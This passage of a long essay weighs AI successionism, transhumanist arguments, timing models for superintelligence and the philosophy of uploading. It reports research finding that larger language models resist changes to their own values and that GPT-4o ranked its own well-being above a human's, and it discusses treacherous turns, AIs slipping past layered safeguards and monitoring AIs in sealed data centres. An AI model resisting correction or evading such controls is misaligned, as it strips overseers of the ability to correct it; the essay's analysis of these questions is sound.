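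Present-day chatbots have certainly learned what people value, and can explain quite well why it would be dreadful to replay a single pleasure for ever. But the first step of Yudkowsky's argument already allowed for that, because a machine can know what people want without wanting it. An image generator only has to produce a face, but a machine heir to humanity has to care about what it has learned, so the useful evidence is about what models choose.

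Mantas Mazeika and colleagues measured the preferences of language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They took about 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, including gains of money, changes in people's lives and events affecting AI systems, and had the models choose between two at a time. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. Then they fitted a score to every outcome, much as chess federations calculate ratings from wins and losses. The scores would fit poorly if a model answered at random, or if it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

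The scores fitted better as the models became more capable, and in the largest ones such circular preferences appeared less than 1% of the time. Larger models also tended to agree with one another more. So the models had something like stable preferences, though not always ones that anybody had wanted. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

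These ratios are shaky. A model that must pick one option cannot indicate that two lives matter equally, and fitting a curve to many slightly lopsided answers can turn a small bias into a large one. Answering a questionnaire is also different from acting, and GPT-4o is now several generations old. Still, the general pattern is informative. The models' preferences concerned recognisably human matters such as lives, health and money, so the hope of inheritance has some basis. But almost no human would endorse valuing one nationality's lives ten times as much as another's, and probably no one at OpenAI chose that ratio.

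These models seem to have picked up a rough approximation of human values from human writing, with errors in unexpected places. How alarming that is depends on whether value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks. The approximation may be good enough for an assistant whose owner can correct it, but far from adequate for a machine that nobody can correct. Mazeika and colleagues also found some reason for concern about correction, since the larger models were more opposed to changes to their own values.

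### What this camp wants now

Few people who worry about alignment want ordinary human life to continue unchanged forever. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 20%, and had challenged Steven Pinker to debate the risk. Pinker declined and wrote him an open letter. Alexander replied in October 2026, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, that each generation of GPT models had been more intelligent than the last, and that nobody had given a good reason why progress should stop just short of the human level.

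Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes the passage that caused the most trouble, in which Alexander contrasts two visions of what to do next. One is to give scientists the time and resources to solve alignment and "enter the future with confidence". The other is to ban smarter-than-human AI forever, "consigning us to a permanent civilizational childhood or an ...". The permanent childhood is what Bostrom calls a crunch. Alexander fears such AI but also fears never building it, which makes sense only if a posthuman future is worth some risk.

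His preferred vision is Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* recommends this scenario, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of advanced chips and move existing chips into data centres that each side could inspect. The planners think the governments could find 98.5% of the existing chips. Companies would then train steadily more capable AIs under a capability ceiling that both countries raised together, and stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the greatest human geniuses.

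Nobody would have to trust these AIs at first, because guards and rival AIs would watch them in sealed data centres while they did tens of billions of researcher-years of work on alignment. Meanwhile, the economy would grow so fast that every citizen's yearly dividend would rise from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The planners don't want to go more slowly because treaties collapse, chips and algorithms keep improving, and a government could use its hidden 1.5% of chips to train a dangerous AI of its own, which they estimate would take over a decade.

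Around 2040, once everyone concerned was very certain that the AIs were fully aligned, people would hand them the "sovereignty layer" of government. Humans would keep the policy layer, so an American president or Chinese leader would still make day-to-day decisions, but an aligned AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse an order to launch them for no reason. If the AIs then said that a safe superintelligence would take until 2100, Alexander would give them that long. He adds that people would probably have conquered ageing by then, which removes the FAQ's main reason for haste.

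This is the top-left future in the table, where existing people survive and prosper among machines that share their aims. Yet it gives machines final authority over some of the most important decisions. Plan A gives AIs this power because they are aligned with humans, whereas Faggella's successor would receive it because it is worthy in itself.

Torres objects that under the plan people willingly hand over *all* the power, and quotes a reader who was shocked by how many AI safety people prefer "human disempowerment (via AI utopia)" to human progress without superior minds. "All" overstates the handover in 2040, given the policy layer. But the two layers would be hard to keep apart in a crisis, because an AI that can refuse to obey a coup has to decide what counts as one, and in doing so it decides who governs.

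Torres also claims, without citing a survey, that approximately all of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want superintelligence to take over. The complaint about consent doesn't depend on that claim. In Alexander's account, the United States and China make the rules, while the remaining countries join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and receive a share of the wealth. Most people would be well provided for under this arrangement but would have had no real vote on whether to enter it.

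Others who accept the argument from fragile value think Plan A relies too much on trust. Yudkowsky now wants an international halt to superintelligence development, and some of his allies would raise human intelligence before anyone tried again. They want the halt to last only until people know how to build a machine that cares about the right things. Alexander would let genius-level AIs help work that out. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could tell whether such AIs were honest, and Plan A needs an answer to that objection before people hand over control of the missiles.

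## Transhumanists who reject the alarm about AI

Plan A would delay superintelligence by ten years, and the halt that Yudkowsky wants could last much longer. Some transhumanists think either delay would be a serious mistake, even though they do not want machines to replace people. They want to live for centuries and become far more intelligent, and they expect advanced AI to make this possible. They agree that human extinction would be a catastrophe, but they think it is unlikely, or that waiting is dangerous too.

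Ben Goertzel, who works on OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), has defended this position since at least 2010. That October he chaired the board of Humanity+, and Michael Vassar, who led the Singularity Institute, was a member. The argument about AI risk therefore divided the leadership of the movement's central organisation. Goertzel had also been the Singularity Institute's director of research while it helped to fund OpenCog, though he says he never directed any of its other research.

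Goertzel made his case in a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published in full. He says he would like to become a "transhuman superbeing" and wants everyone else to have the same chance. But he doesn't want anyone forced into it, and he hopes the "good old fashioned human race" will continue if some people prefer to stay as they are.

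His book *A Cosmist Manifesto* came out in the same year. He later summarised Cosmism as valuing life, joy, growth, choice and discovery above the particulars of present-day humanity. A supporter of replacement could agree with that ranking, but because it includes choice, it also gives a Cosmist a reason to leave unenhanced people alone. It gives less protection against people gradually dying out by their own choice.

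### Whether disaster is likely or only possible

The "Scary Idea" is Goertzel's name for the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He couldn't find a clear argument for it, so he reconstructed one from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for them.
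3. Once an AI reached a certain level, it would probably improve itself too quickly for anyone to stop it, which is known as a hard takeoff.
4. A hard takeoff would almost certainly go badly unless the AI had started from a provably friendly design.

He finds the first premise plausible and doubts the rest. Human values have changed a great deal over history, and he considers them fairly robust. He thinks a hard takeoff is possible, but only after a system has plainly reached the level of a very intelligent human, and he expects systems to reach that level gradually. He mainly objects that people at the institute showed that something frightening was possible and then spoke as though it were likely.

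In 2010 Goertzel named Bostrom among the thinkers who didn't accept the Scary Idea, but five years later he thought Bostrom was its most rigorous defender. Goertzel (2015) reviews Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in a journal article with the same main title, and objects to the book's reliance on what is possible "in principle". According to classical thermodynamics, he writes, your head could in principle reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, but this is so unlikely that nobody worries about it. He argues that a superintelligence could perhaps have almost any goal in the same sense, but engineers won't pick one at random. They will design it, teach it and live with it, and its descendants won't be random either.

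Goertzel is right that the orthogonality thesis alone does not establish how likely an outcome is. But physicists can explain why the chicken is improbable, and nobody has a comparable explanation for why a superintelligence would care about people. Goertzel admits that his optimism rests on intuition. If nobody can estimate the danger, it could just as easily be larger than he thinks as smaller.

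He also concedes much of the six claims he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He tends to agree with the first four, the last of which is that an AI with human-friendly goals will probably stop pursuing them if it can modify itself freely. He partly accepts the fifth, that a self-modifying superintelligence will most likely end up with goals that have little in common with human values. The only one he mostly rejects is the sixth, that such a superintelligence would quite likely destroy humanity.

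Much of his optimism therefore depends on people surviving alongside machines that are vastly more powerful and may not care about them. He suggests that such machines might go somewhere we can't detect and leave us alone, and he notes that humans haven't made ants obsolete. But humans have destroyed many ant colonies by building over them. There are also far more ants than people, and they live in far more separate groups, so our species would be much easier to wipe out by accident.

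Goertzel's practical proposal is stronger. He would build early AGIs such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and decide what to do next once people know more. This would produce evidence that theory alone can't. But an AI might behave well while it is weak and stop once it is strong, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Goertzel sees no reason to expect one, and suggests looking for the conditions that produce such behaviour in AIs less capable than people. That would be useful, though a weak AI might behave well only because it couldn't get away with behaving badly.

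### Whether the problem is reward

Goertzel's other main objection is that Bostrom's examples show what is wrong with a simplistic way of building AI, as a system that maximises reward. Such a system looks for whatever will raise some measure of success. Bostrom imagines telling one to make us smile, and it paralyses our faces into permanent grins. If its makers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Goertzel thinks an AI with a different design might absorb complicated human values by living among people, without anyone having to write them down.

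Goertzel prefers the idea of "open-ended intelligence", from the researchers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas. They hold that intelligence develops as many interacting parts organise themselves and respond to their surroundings, without being directed at a goal fixed in advance. Goertzel's model is child development. A girl of fifteen is better at getting what she wants than she was at five, but she also wants different things. He therefore finds it very unlikely that a superintelligence would devote itself for ever to something as stupid as making paperclips, an example Bostrom and Yudkowsky often use.

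Goertzel is right that the grinning faces are a fault only of systems that maximise a crude measure as if it were the real aim. But his alternative is an AI that rewrites its goals, and people couldn't know in advance what goals it would end up with. Parents can accept that a child's desires will change because they know roughly how human beings turn out. Goertzel even argues that in a struggle between AIs, the winners would probably be those willing to create successors very different from themselves. If so, any kindness the first generation learned from people might not last.

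Goertzel also doubts that anyone could prove an AGI safe. Physicists may revise the laws that the proof depends on, and nobody knows how to turn "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. If proof is impossible, people could either accept weaker evidence or not build the machine. Goertzel would accept weaker evidence because he thinks that without AGI, humanity is in danger from engineered diseases and other weapons that become easier to make every year. He worries more about malicious people using early AGIs than about a hard takeoff.

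Finally, Goertzel objects to letting a small elite control the work. Bostrom had suggested that an international project might have to isolate its scientists from the outside world. The Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye told Goertzel that restricting development to a chosen few was "the highway to tyranny". Goertzel would rather let programmers everywhere contribute, though he admits that a dictator could copy their code. This fits awkwardly with his idea of an "AGI Nanny" that would police dangerous technologies while more advanced AI emerged at a measured pace. He grants that this would be a police state of sorts but hopes it would be compassionate.

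### The debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky debated these questions at an online Humanity+ event. All four had been regulars on the Extropians' mailing list. In *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) invited people to hear "longtime friends with different views" and said the aim was not consensus.

More relied on the proactionary principle, which he had proposed in 2005 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. Under this principle, people who want to restrict a technology should consider the harm the restriction would do, including the benefits lost, and keep the restriction in proportion to the probability and size of the danger. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of the recording, he pointed out that everyone is dying of ageing, and argued that if AGI could prevent this, blocking it would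 lead to deaths. He also thought that only a global authoritarian regime could stop people from building AI, and that such a regime would itself be an existential threat to freedom.

The principle doesn't settle how fast to develop AI. If the danger is extinction, a severe restriction could be proportionate even if the probability were fairly low. More's position therefore depends on his thinking that extinction is very unlikely or that the restrictions would be very harmful. His worry about authoritarian control is reasonable, given how Yudkowsky would enforce a ban. Asked about countries that broke an agreement, Yudkowsky imagined the United States and China bombing North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons.

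Sandberg took the risks more seriously than More did, but favoured what safety engineers call the Swiss cheese model, which layers imperfect safeguards like slices of cheese so that a failure gets through only where the holes line up. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, all three fail one time in a thousand. Sandberg conceded that the stack would fail eventually, and asked whether people could add enough layers to be reasonably safe. Yudkowsky replied that the title of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, did not mean that AI "might maybe possibly" kill people.

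The arithmetic works only if the safeguards fail independently. A superintelligence that wanted to escape would try to get past all of them at once, so they might well fail together. Sandberg compared threats such as nuclear weapons, which need control from above, with computer viruses, which antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep in check well enough. He suggested that AI might fall somewhere in between. But defences against viruses improve because people survive each attack and learn from it, which would be impossible if the first serious failure of a superintelligence killed everyone.

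More also asked why AIs with different origins and training would all turn against people. He suggested that some might compromise or settle for achieving their aims well enough. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to you, is no better for you than an AI with one. He gave the example of Bill Gates, who wants many different things but isn't going to give you a billion dollars. This is a good answer to anyone who expects an AI with complex goals to be kind, but a weaker one to the suggestion that AIs might restrain one another. People could benefit from a balance of power even if none of the AIs aimed to help them, though the AIs would still need some reason not to divide the world between themselves.

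More added that language models were reaching their limits and hadn't done anything truly novel. Even if he was right, that would only postpone the problem until someone found a better design, and progress since January has made his claim harder to defend.

Vita-More wanted people to adapt as machine intelligence grows. Stellar Moments credits her with the phrase "bilateral alignment", meaning that people should give some weight to AIs' preferences as well as expect AIs to respect people. She argued that an AI's ability to express preferences might be enough to give it moral status, and that each side in a relationship should leave something for the other, because others will stop trading with someone who takes everything. This is sensible advice for dealing with anyone who needs something from you, but a superintelligence might not need anything people could offer.

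The futurist Giulio Prisco wrote the Cosmists' list of convictions with Goertzel. In his Mindplex commentary *An extropian festival* (2026), he says we should get used to thinking of AIs as conscious persons and as "our mind children", a phrase Moravec also used. Prisco wants peaceful coexistence but believes the future belongs to AGI and superintelligence. He is therefore closer to the supporters of succession than either More or Goertzel is.

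Prisco calls himself "not a detached observer but a member of the transhumanist camp", which he contrasts with the "doomers". This contrast is wrong about Yudkowsky, who also wants people to become far more intelligent and told the others that he had more hope for enhancing humans than for building AI safely. In the recording, Yudkowsky says the four have "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". Goertzel had found similar common ground with Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of the Singularity Institute. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, began by agreeing that involuntary death is bad and avoidable, and that merging with technology can enhance people.

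### What a year's delay might cost

Goertzel's critics accused him of risking everyone's death. He replied that avoiding beneficial AGI because of speculative concerns amounted to "killing my grandma". If delaying AI causes deaths, it should be possible to estimate how many, but whether he is right depends on how much the delay would improve safety.

Suppose that a successful superintelligence would quickly end nearly all deaths. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, so about 0.7% of the population would die during a year's delay. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million people on average. For existing people, the delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.7 points, for example from 10% to 9.2%. The break-even point is lower when the risk is very high, because AI would have killed many of those 60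 million anyway. At a risk of 50%, it is only about 0.4 points.

The calculation shows why people with the same values can disagree so sharply about speed. Someone who puts the total risk at 1% shouldn't accept a delay of even a year and a half, because it could remove at most one percentage point of risk. Alexander puts the risk at 20%, so a delay of more than twenty years would be worthwhile if it eliminated all of that risk.

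The calculation leaves out everyone who might be born later. Including them would strongly favour caution, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing. It also leaves out futures in which people survive but lose control of their lives. Some of the omissions weigh against delay. A delay might not make AI any safer, and it would leave people exposed to wars and engineered diseases that a friendly superintelligence could prevent. But if AI couldn't cure ageing, far fewer of the 60 million deaths would count against delay. Many people also think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, a distinction that matters if a few companies are taking the risk on everyone's behalf.

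Waiting to deploy AGI has existential risks of its own, so concern for humanity's future doesn't always favour a long delay. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the risks of waiting with those of deployment. He was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he found that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept even larger risks.

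### Bostrom on when to launch

In 2002, Bostrom left open how much the survival of people now alive contributes to a desirable future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what follows if only those people's interests count. He compares the decision to build superintelligence to that of a patient with fatal heart disease, who must choose between having a dangerous operation now and waiting for a safer one. He thinks it is wrong to compare it to Russian roulette.

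His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average without it. He assumes that superintelligence, if it doesn't kill everyone, would give people the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that it kills everyone is x, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

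This figure depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give a limit of 33%. The first model also treats 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as 40, though Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. And because the model uses an average, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people, which few of us would consider good for humanity, would score as well as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone.

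In Bostrom's second model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best time to launch superintelligence is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r is the speed at which the risk declines. If the risk is already that low, they should launch immediately. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, the constant rate at which people live another 40 years on average.

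That choice makes people too impatient over short periods. A death rate of 2.5% would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. The table shows the results of his formula at both rates, assuming that research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year.

| Risk if launched now | Best delay at Bostrom's 2.5% death rate | Best delay at today's rate of about 0.75% |
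|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 8.6 years |
| 50% | 7.3 years | 12.7 years |

The delays in the last column are slightly too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, at some levels of risk, a wait of several years looks sensible using today's death rate, while an almost immediate launch looks better using Bostrom's.

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the delay, because old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to hurry. Effective treatments for ageing that didn't need superintelligence could lengthen it considerably. His most important refinement is to separate the time before engineers can build AGI from any pause afterwards. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after that point, when researchers can examine the actual system and use it to help them. He therefore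 often finds it best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom says the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, including secret military programmes and a temporary ban that becomes permanent. In a note to the online version, he adds that he had also planned to cover reducing existential risk, but put it off to future work that might never get done.

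Bostrom's critics doubt that readers will remember these limits. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* at the forum LessWrong expected people to quote its calculation, which assumed away almost every moral and practical problem, as evidence that faster AI development was better. Bostrom replied that he didn't endorse the paper's ethical standpoint as the whole truth, but thought it might be part of a more plausible view. Under Bostrom's model, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, would gain more than most people from faster development. Yet in *Full speed ahead* he describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

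Bostrom and Alexander both want time to study very capable AIs before anyone creates or releases something that people can't control. They disagree mainly about the years before that. Alexander wants governments to slow the approach to superintelligence, while Bostrom would mostly hurry through the early stages and delay at the end. His plan requires companies to stop voluntarily, or governments to make them stop, just when the technology has become most valuable.

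## Whether becoming posthuman is itself a form of replacement

In Bostrom's first model, a successful superintelligence would give people now alive about 1,400 more years each. They benefit only if they are the ones who live those years. If uploading produces a different person, or if enhancement removes everything the original person cared about, then transhumanists who hope to become posthuman would also be replaced, by different people with the same names.

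Torres argues that turning people into posthumans would end *Homo sapiens* as surely as building machines to replace it. Whether the species survives is a separate question from whether individual people do, because every living person could survive a change that left no members of the species.

### Uploading Dave

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three kinds of uploading. In destructive uploading, technicians slice up the brain to scan it. Gradual uploading replaces the neurons one at a time. Nondestructive uploading would need a scanner that could record a brain in enough detail to run a copy without harming the original, and no such scanner was in prospect when Chalmers wrote. Anyone considering these procedures would want to know whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

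Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness requires living tissue. Chalmers thinks it doesn't. He imagines a gradual upload in which each artificial part does exactly what the old neuron did, so the patient goes on talking and behaving as before. If the finished upload isn't conscious, her consciousness must have either vanished suddenly or faded gradually. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron ended a rich inner life. If it faded, at some stage she saw the world in black and white while sincerely praising the colours of the sunset. Chalmers finds both hard to believe, and concludes that she would remain conscious throughout.

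This is a good argument but not a proof. She praises the sunset because of how her brain is organised, and that hasn't changed, so she would say the same things whether or not she still saw colours. Someone who thinks experience depends on living cells can accept that she would be badly mistaken about her own mind.

Even a conscious upload might be a different person. Chalmers points out that a twin who matched him molecule for molecule would have the same kinds of experience, but if someone killed him and spared the twin, he would still be dead.

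Suppose technicians upload a man named Dave without harming him. There are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave, who has the original body, is still Dave and that DigiDave is a copy. But then it's hard to see why DigiDave would have been Dave if the technicians had destroyed the original brain, since DigiDave himself would have been no different.

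Now suppose that they replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. After one month he is surely still Dave, and another 1% doesn't seem enough to turn him into someone else. After 100 months he has no living brain, yet he didn't die in any of those months. Anyone who insists that he died in a particular month can divide that month into smaller and smaller steps, and will end up claiming that the loss of one neuron killed him, even though people lose neurons all the time. One could say instead that Dave died gradually, but Chalmers replies that brains also replace their matter over the years, and nobody thinks this is slowly killing us.

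The technicians could then work faster and finish in hours or seconds. If Dave survives the slow version, it isn't obvious why speed should kill him, and the fastest possible version replaces the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading. A pessimist can answer that a person survives only because of the intermediate stages. A ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced the planks one by one, but an exact duplicate from another yard is a new ship. Chalmers thinks this is the pessimist's best reply, though he suspects that the question about the ship is partly about words and that the question about survival is not.

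### What the theories of identity conclude

Psychological theories of personal identity, like the one Bostrom reports, require a person's memories and character to carry over. Biological theories require her brain or body to survive. Closest-continuer theories identify her with whichever later being is most closely related to her, as long as the relation is close enough. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that identity isn't what matters in survival. If surgeons put the two halves of a person's brain into two bodies and both halves worked, she could not be identical to both of the resulting people, but Parfit thought she would have what matters twice over. The table applies these views to Dave, assuming that uploads can be conscious.

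| View | Destructive uploading | Nondestructive uploading | Gradual uploading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Dave survives | Both have an equal claim, so the theory needs another rule | Dave survives |
| Biological | Dave dies | Dave is BioDave | Dave dies before the process is complete |
| Closest continuer | Dave survives | Dave is BioDave | Dave survives |
| Parfit's | Dave keeps what matters | Dave keeps what matters in both | Dave keeps what matters |

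Every view has an awkward consequence. On the closest-continuer theory, whether DigiDave is Dave depends on whether a brain still exists in the next room. Biological theorists have to identify a point at which the gradual procedure kills a man, even though he notices nothing. If Dave survives in both beings, as a follower of Parfit could say, it's unclear why BioDave should get the house.

Parfit's view also weakens the contrast between surviving and being succeeded. Once Dave knows how much of his mind will continue after destructive uploading, he can stop asking whether the upload is really him, which makes the procedure less frightening. A very long life becomes less reassuring, though, because memory and character change over centuries even in a healthy body. Dave might therefore be more closely connected to an upload made tomorrow than to himself at 700.

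In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) argues that uploading never preserves the person, because anyone could copy an uploaded mind as easily as a file, whereas selves can't be duplicated. If a copy in France and a copy in China were both you, you would be in two places at once, and if one of them died, you would be both alive and dead.

The example shows that the two copies can't both be you, at least in the ordinary sense, but not that a single upload isn't you, because there is then no other candidate. Nor is being easy to copy enough to stop something from being a self. If it were, we would all stop being selves once someone built the teletransporter Chalmers discusses, which makes molecule-for-molecule duplicates of biological people.

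Philosophers are divided too. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, which Chalmers cites, 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17% towards a biological one. Another 12% thought that survival involves a further fact, which even someone who knew everything physical and mental about the case might not know. Asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds people from new matter, 38% favoured survival and 31% favoured death. The survey had no question about uploading.

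Uploading people would not settle whether they survive it. Chalmers expects that once people have friends with partly artificial brains, most will find it absurd to think that the procedure kills anyone. He is probably right about what they will think, but DigiDave, the digital copy in his example, would remember being Dave and sincerely claim to be him whether or not he was. He would do so even if BioDave, the biological original, were still alive and disagreed.

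Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, and says he would happily choose it over life in an increasingly slow body. He would hesitate to undergo destructive uploading, which is the only kind Altman's arrangement with Nectome offers unless someone could first revive Altman's preserved brain. Destructive uploading may still be sensible for a man who will otherwise be dead, but it would be reckless for a healthy man of 40.

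### Agar on losing what you value

In the argument for gradual uploading, circuits replace Dave's neurons over 100 months. Each circuit does exactly what the neurons it replaced did, so Dave ends up with the same wishes, jokes and blind spots. People who seek enhancement want their minds to work differently. The argument therefore doesn't show that they would survive radical enhancement, however gradual.

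The philosopher Nicholas Agar supports moderate enhancement, up to about the level of the most gifted people who have lived. He opposes going far beyond, for example, Albert Einstein's intellect or the 122 years that Jeanne Calment lived. Agar warns in *Humanity's End* (2010) that the most dramatic ways of improving our minds could kill us. He also thinks people who survived might lose experiences of great value.

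His later book, *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), links the threat to autobiographical memory, which John Danaher, writing for the IEET, describes as roughly the story we tell ourselves about who we are and what has happened to us. A radically enhanced woman might be able to recall every minute of the summer when she taught her son to swim, but find it as dull as a list of train times, so that it would no longer be part of a story she cared about.

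Agar calls a change transformative if it gives someone good reason to evaluate her experiences, beliefs or achievements very differently. His illustration, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over sleeping people. The victims keep all their memories but identify completely with the aliens' values. They are presumably pleased with the result, but their pleasure gives no one else a reason to undergo the change. Bostrom's comparison with growing up doesn't persuade Agar either, because he thinks radical enhancement would disrupt a person's psychology more.

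*Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* observes that many people regard certain relationships as part of who they are. An enhancement that might change how they feel about those relationships is therefore less attractive to them than it looks from outside. This objection is much stronger for some enhancements than for others. A woman who stops ageing can love her husband for the same reasons as before. If her intelligence grew a thousandfold, she might still love him, but as people love toddlers and dogs rather than as an equal.

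The philosopher Russell Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, replies that people already make transformative choices. They have children, join the army or train as doctors, knowing that their priorities will change. Their existing values include some openness to such change, and few people want to keep all their present values for ever. Blackford also points out that refusing enhancement doesn't preserve everything we value, because old age takes away abilities and pleasures too. He thinks a clear decline from our peak resembles death in some ways.

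He concedes that radical enhancement is riskier than parenthood in one respect. Someone who wants children can watch parents and ask them about it, but nobody has yet become posthuman. He therefore wants people to get there by moderate steps, with chances to stop and take stock. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, likewise presents moderate enhancement as a non-radical path to radical enhancement.

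Becoming posthuman in small steps helps guard against accidents. It helps less if the steps affect the person's judgement, because the earlier steps will have changed the person who decides whether to take the next one. If each step made a woman care slightly less about her family, she might approve every one and end up as if someone who didn't care about them had replaced her. To prevent this, her family would need a say in reviewing the changes, or she would need a way to reverse them.

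Agar's objection gives people a strong reason to refuse enhancements that would weaken their attachments, but it doesn't show that everyone who changes deeply has been replaced. A man who joins a strict religious order may lose interest in his old friends without having died. Someone considering enhancement could also choose changes that made them more patient and affectionate, a choice that people displaced by machines would not have.

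### Torres on the end of *Homo sapiens*

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes transforming human beings from replacing them with newly built machines, but thinks either would end the species. According to Torres, most transhumanists and AI-safety advocates want posthumans who are transformed human beings. They hope that an aligned superintelligence will help them merge with machines or upload themselves. Successionists want machines built from scratch, which Torres compares to an invasive species on an island. Torres considers both groups "pro-extinctionist" and objects to journalists who write as though successionists were the only such group in Silicon Valley.

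Torres divides the programme into two steps, which are to create or become a new posthuman species and then to replace humanity with it. People who accept only the first step hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, and people who accept both hold the replacement view. Torres considers coexistence "totally implausible", for reasons that run roughly as follows:

1. Posthumans would run the world.
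2. People who stayed as they are would be useless to them.
3. Those people would still consume resources that posthumans could put to uses they considered better.
4. Posthumans would have no other reason to keep them.

If all four are true, *Homo sapiens* would die out soon after posthumans took over, even if nobody had planned it.

That is a forecast. The evidence is weaker for calling people pro-extinctionists, which is a claim about what they want. Torres applies the label to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, because he has discussed much longer lives, altered biology and uploading, but admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Someone can want uploading to be available without wanting everyone else to disappear. Torres also counts Alexander as a pro-extinctionist, although under Plan A unenhanced citizens would grow rich after AI had made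 their work unnecessary.

Torres's evidence about Yudkowsky is mixed. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* quotes a footnote in Yudkowsky's book with Soares saying that Earth-originating life, which for them includes superhuman AI minds, "should eventually go forth and fill the stars with fun and wonder". So he does want posthumans of some kind. Torres also quotes him, omitting words mid-sentence, as willing to sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way to create superintelligences that cared about one another, and if it would work reliably. That is a striking position, but it concerns a choice between terrible options, and he has spent two decades trying to prevent anyone from having to make it.

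Torres makes a stronger case about vocabulary, distinguishing terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares warn about the extinction of "humanity" while using the word to include posthuman descendants. Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which concerns Earth-originating intelligent life, creates the same ambiguity. A transhumanist who promises to prevent human extinction could therefore mean either kind.

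But terminal extinction covers very different events too. Posthumans might starve everyone who refused to change. Or everyone might choose to change gradually, as the blog post *AI Will Not Replace Us. We Will Replace Ourselves* imagines, with replacement organs, then memory implants, then constant help from AI. "The last human may never die," it suggests, because the word "human" would no longer fit. The first case kills people, while the second at most ends their membership of a species. Blackford means this second kind of change when he writes that a metamorphosis of our species "is not the same as death".

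Some radical enhancements wouldn't end the species. Ageless people, unlike uploads, could still be *Homo sapiens*. Agar defines a species, as biologists do, as a population whose members can breed with one another and not with outsiders, and thinks radically enhanced people might well stop breeding with everyone else. Blackford doubts this, since an ageless woman could still fall in love with an ordinary man and have his children. Torres still counts the investor Peter Thiel, who wants an immortal, greatly altered body but not an upload, among those whose views would supplant the species.

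The contrast between transformed humans and new machines also fades with time. Only the first posthumans would once have been human. Their children might begin life as software, and after a few generations the main difference between the two camps' successors might be their ancestry. That difference would still matter if it affected how the successors treated everyone else.

### The cost of sparing Earth

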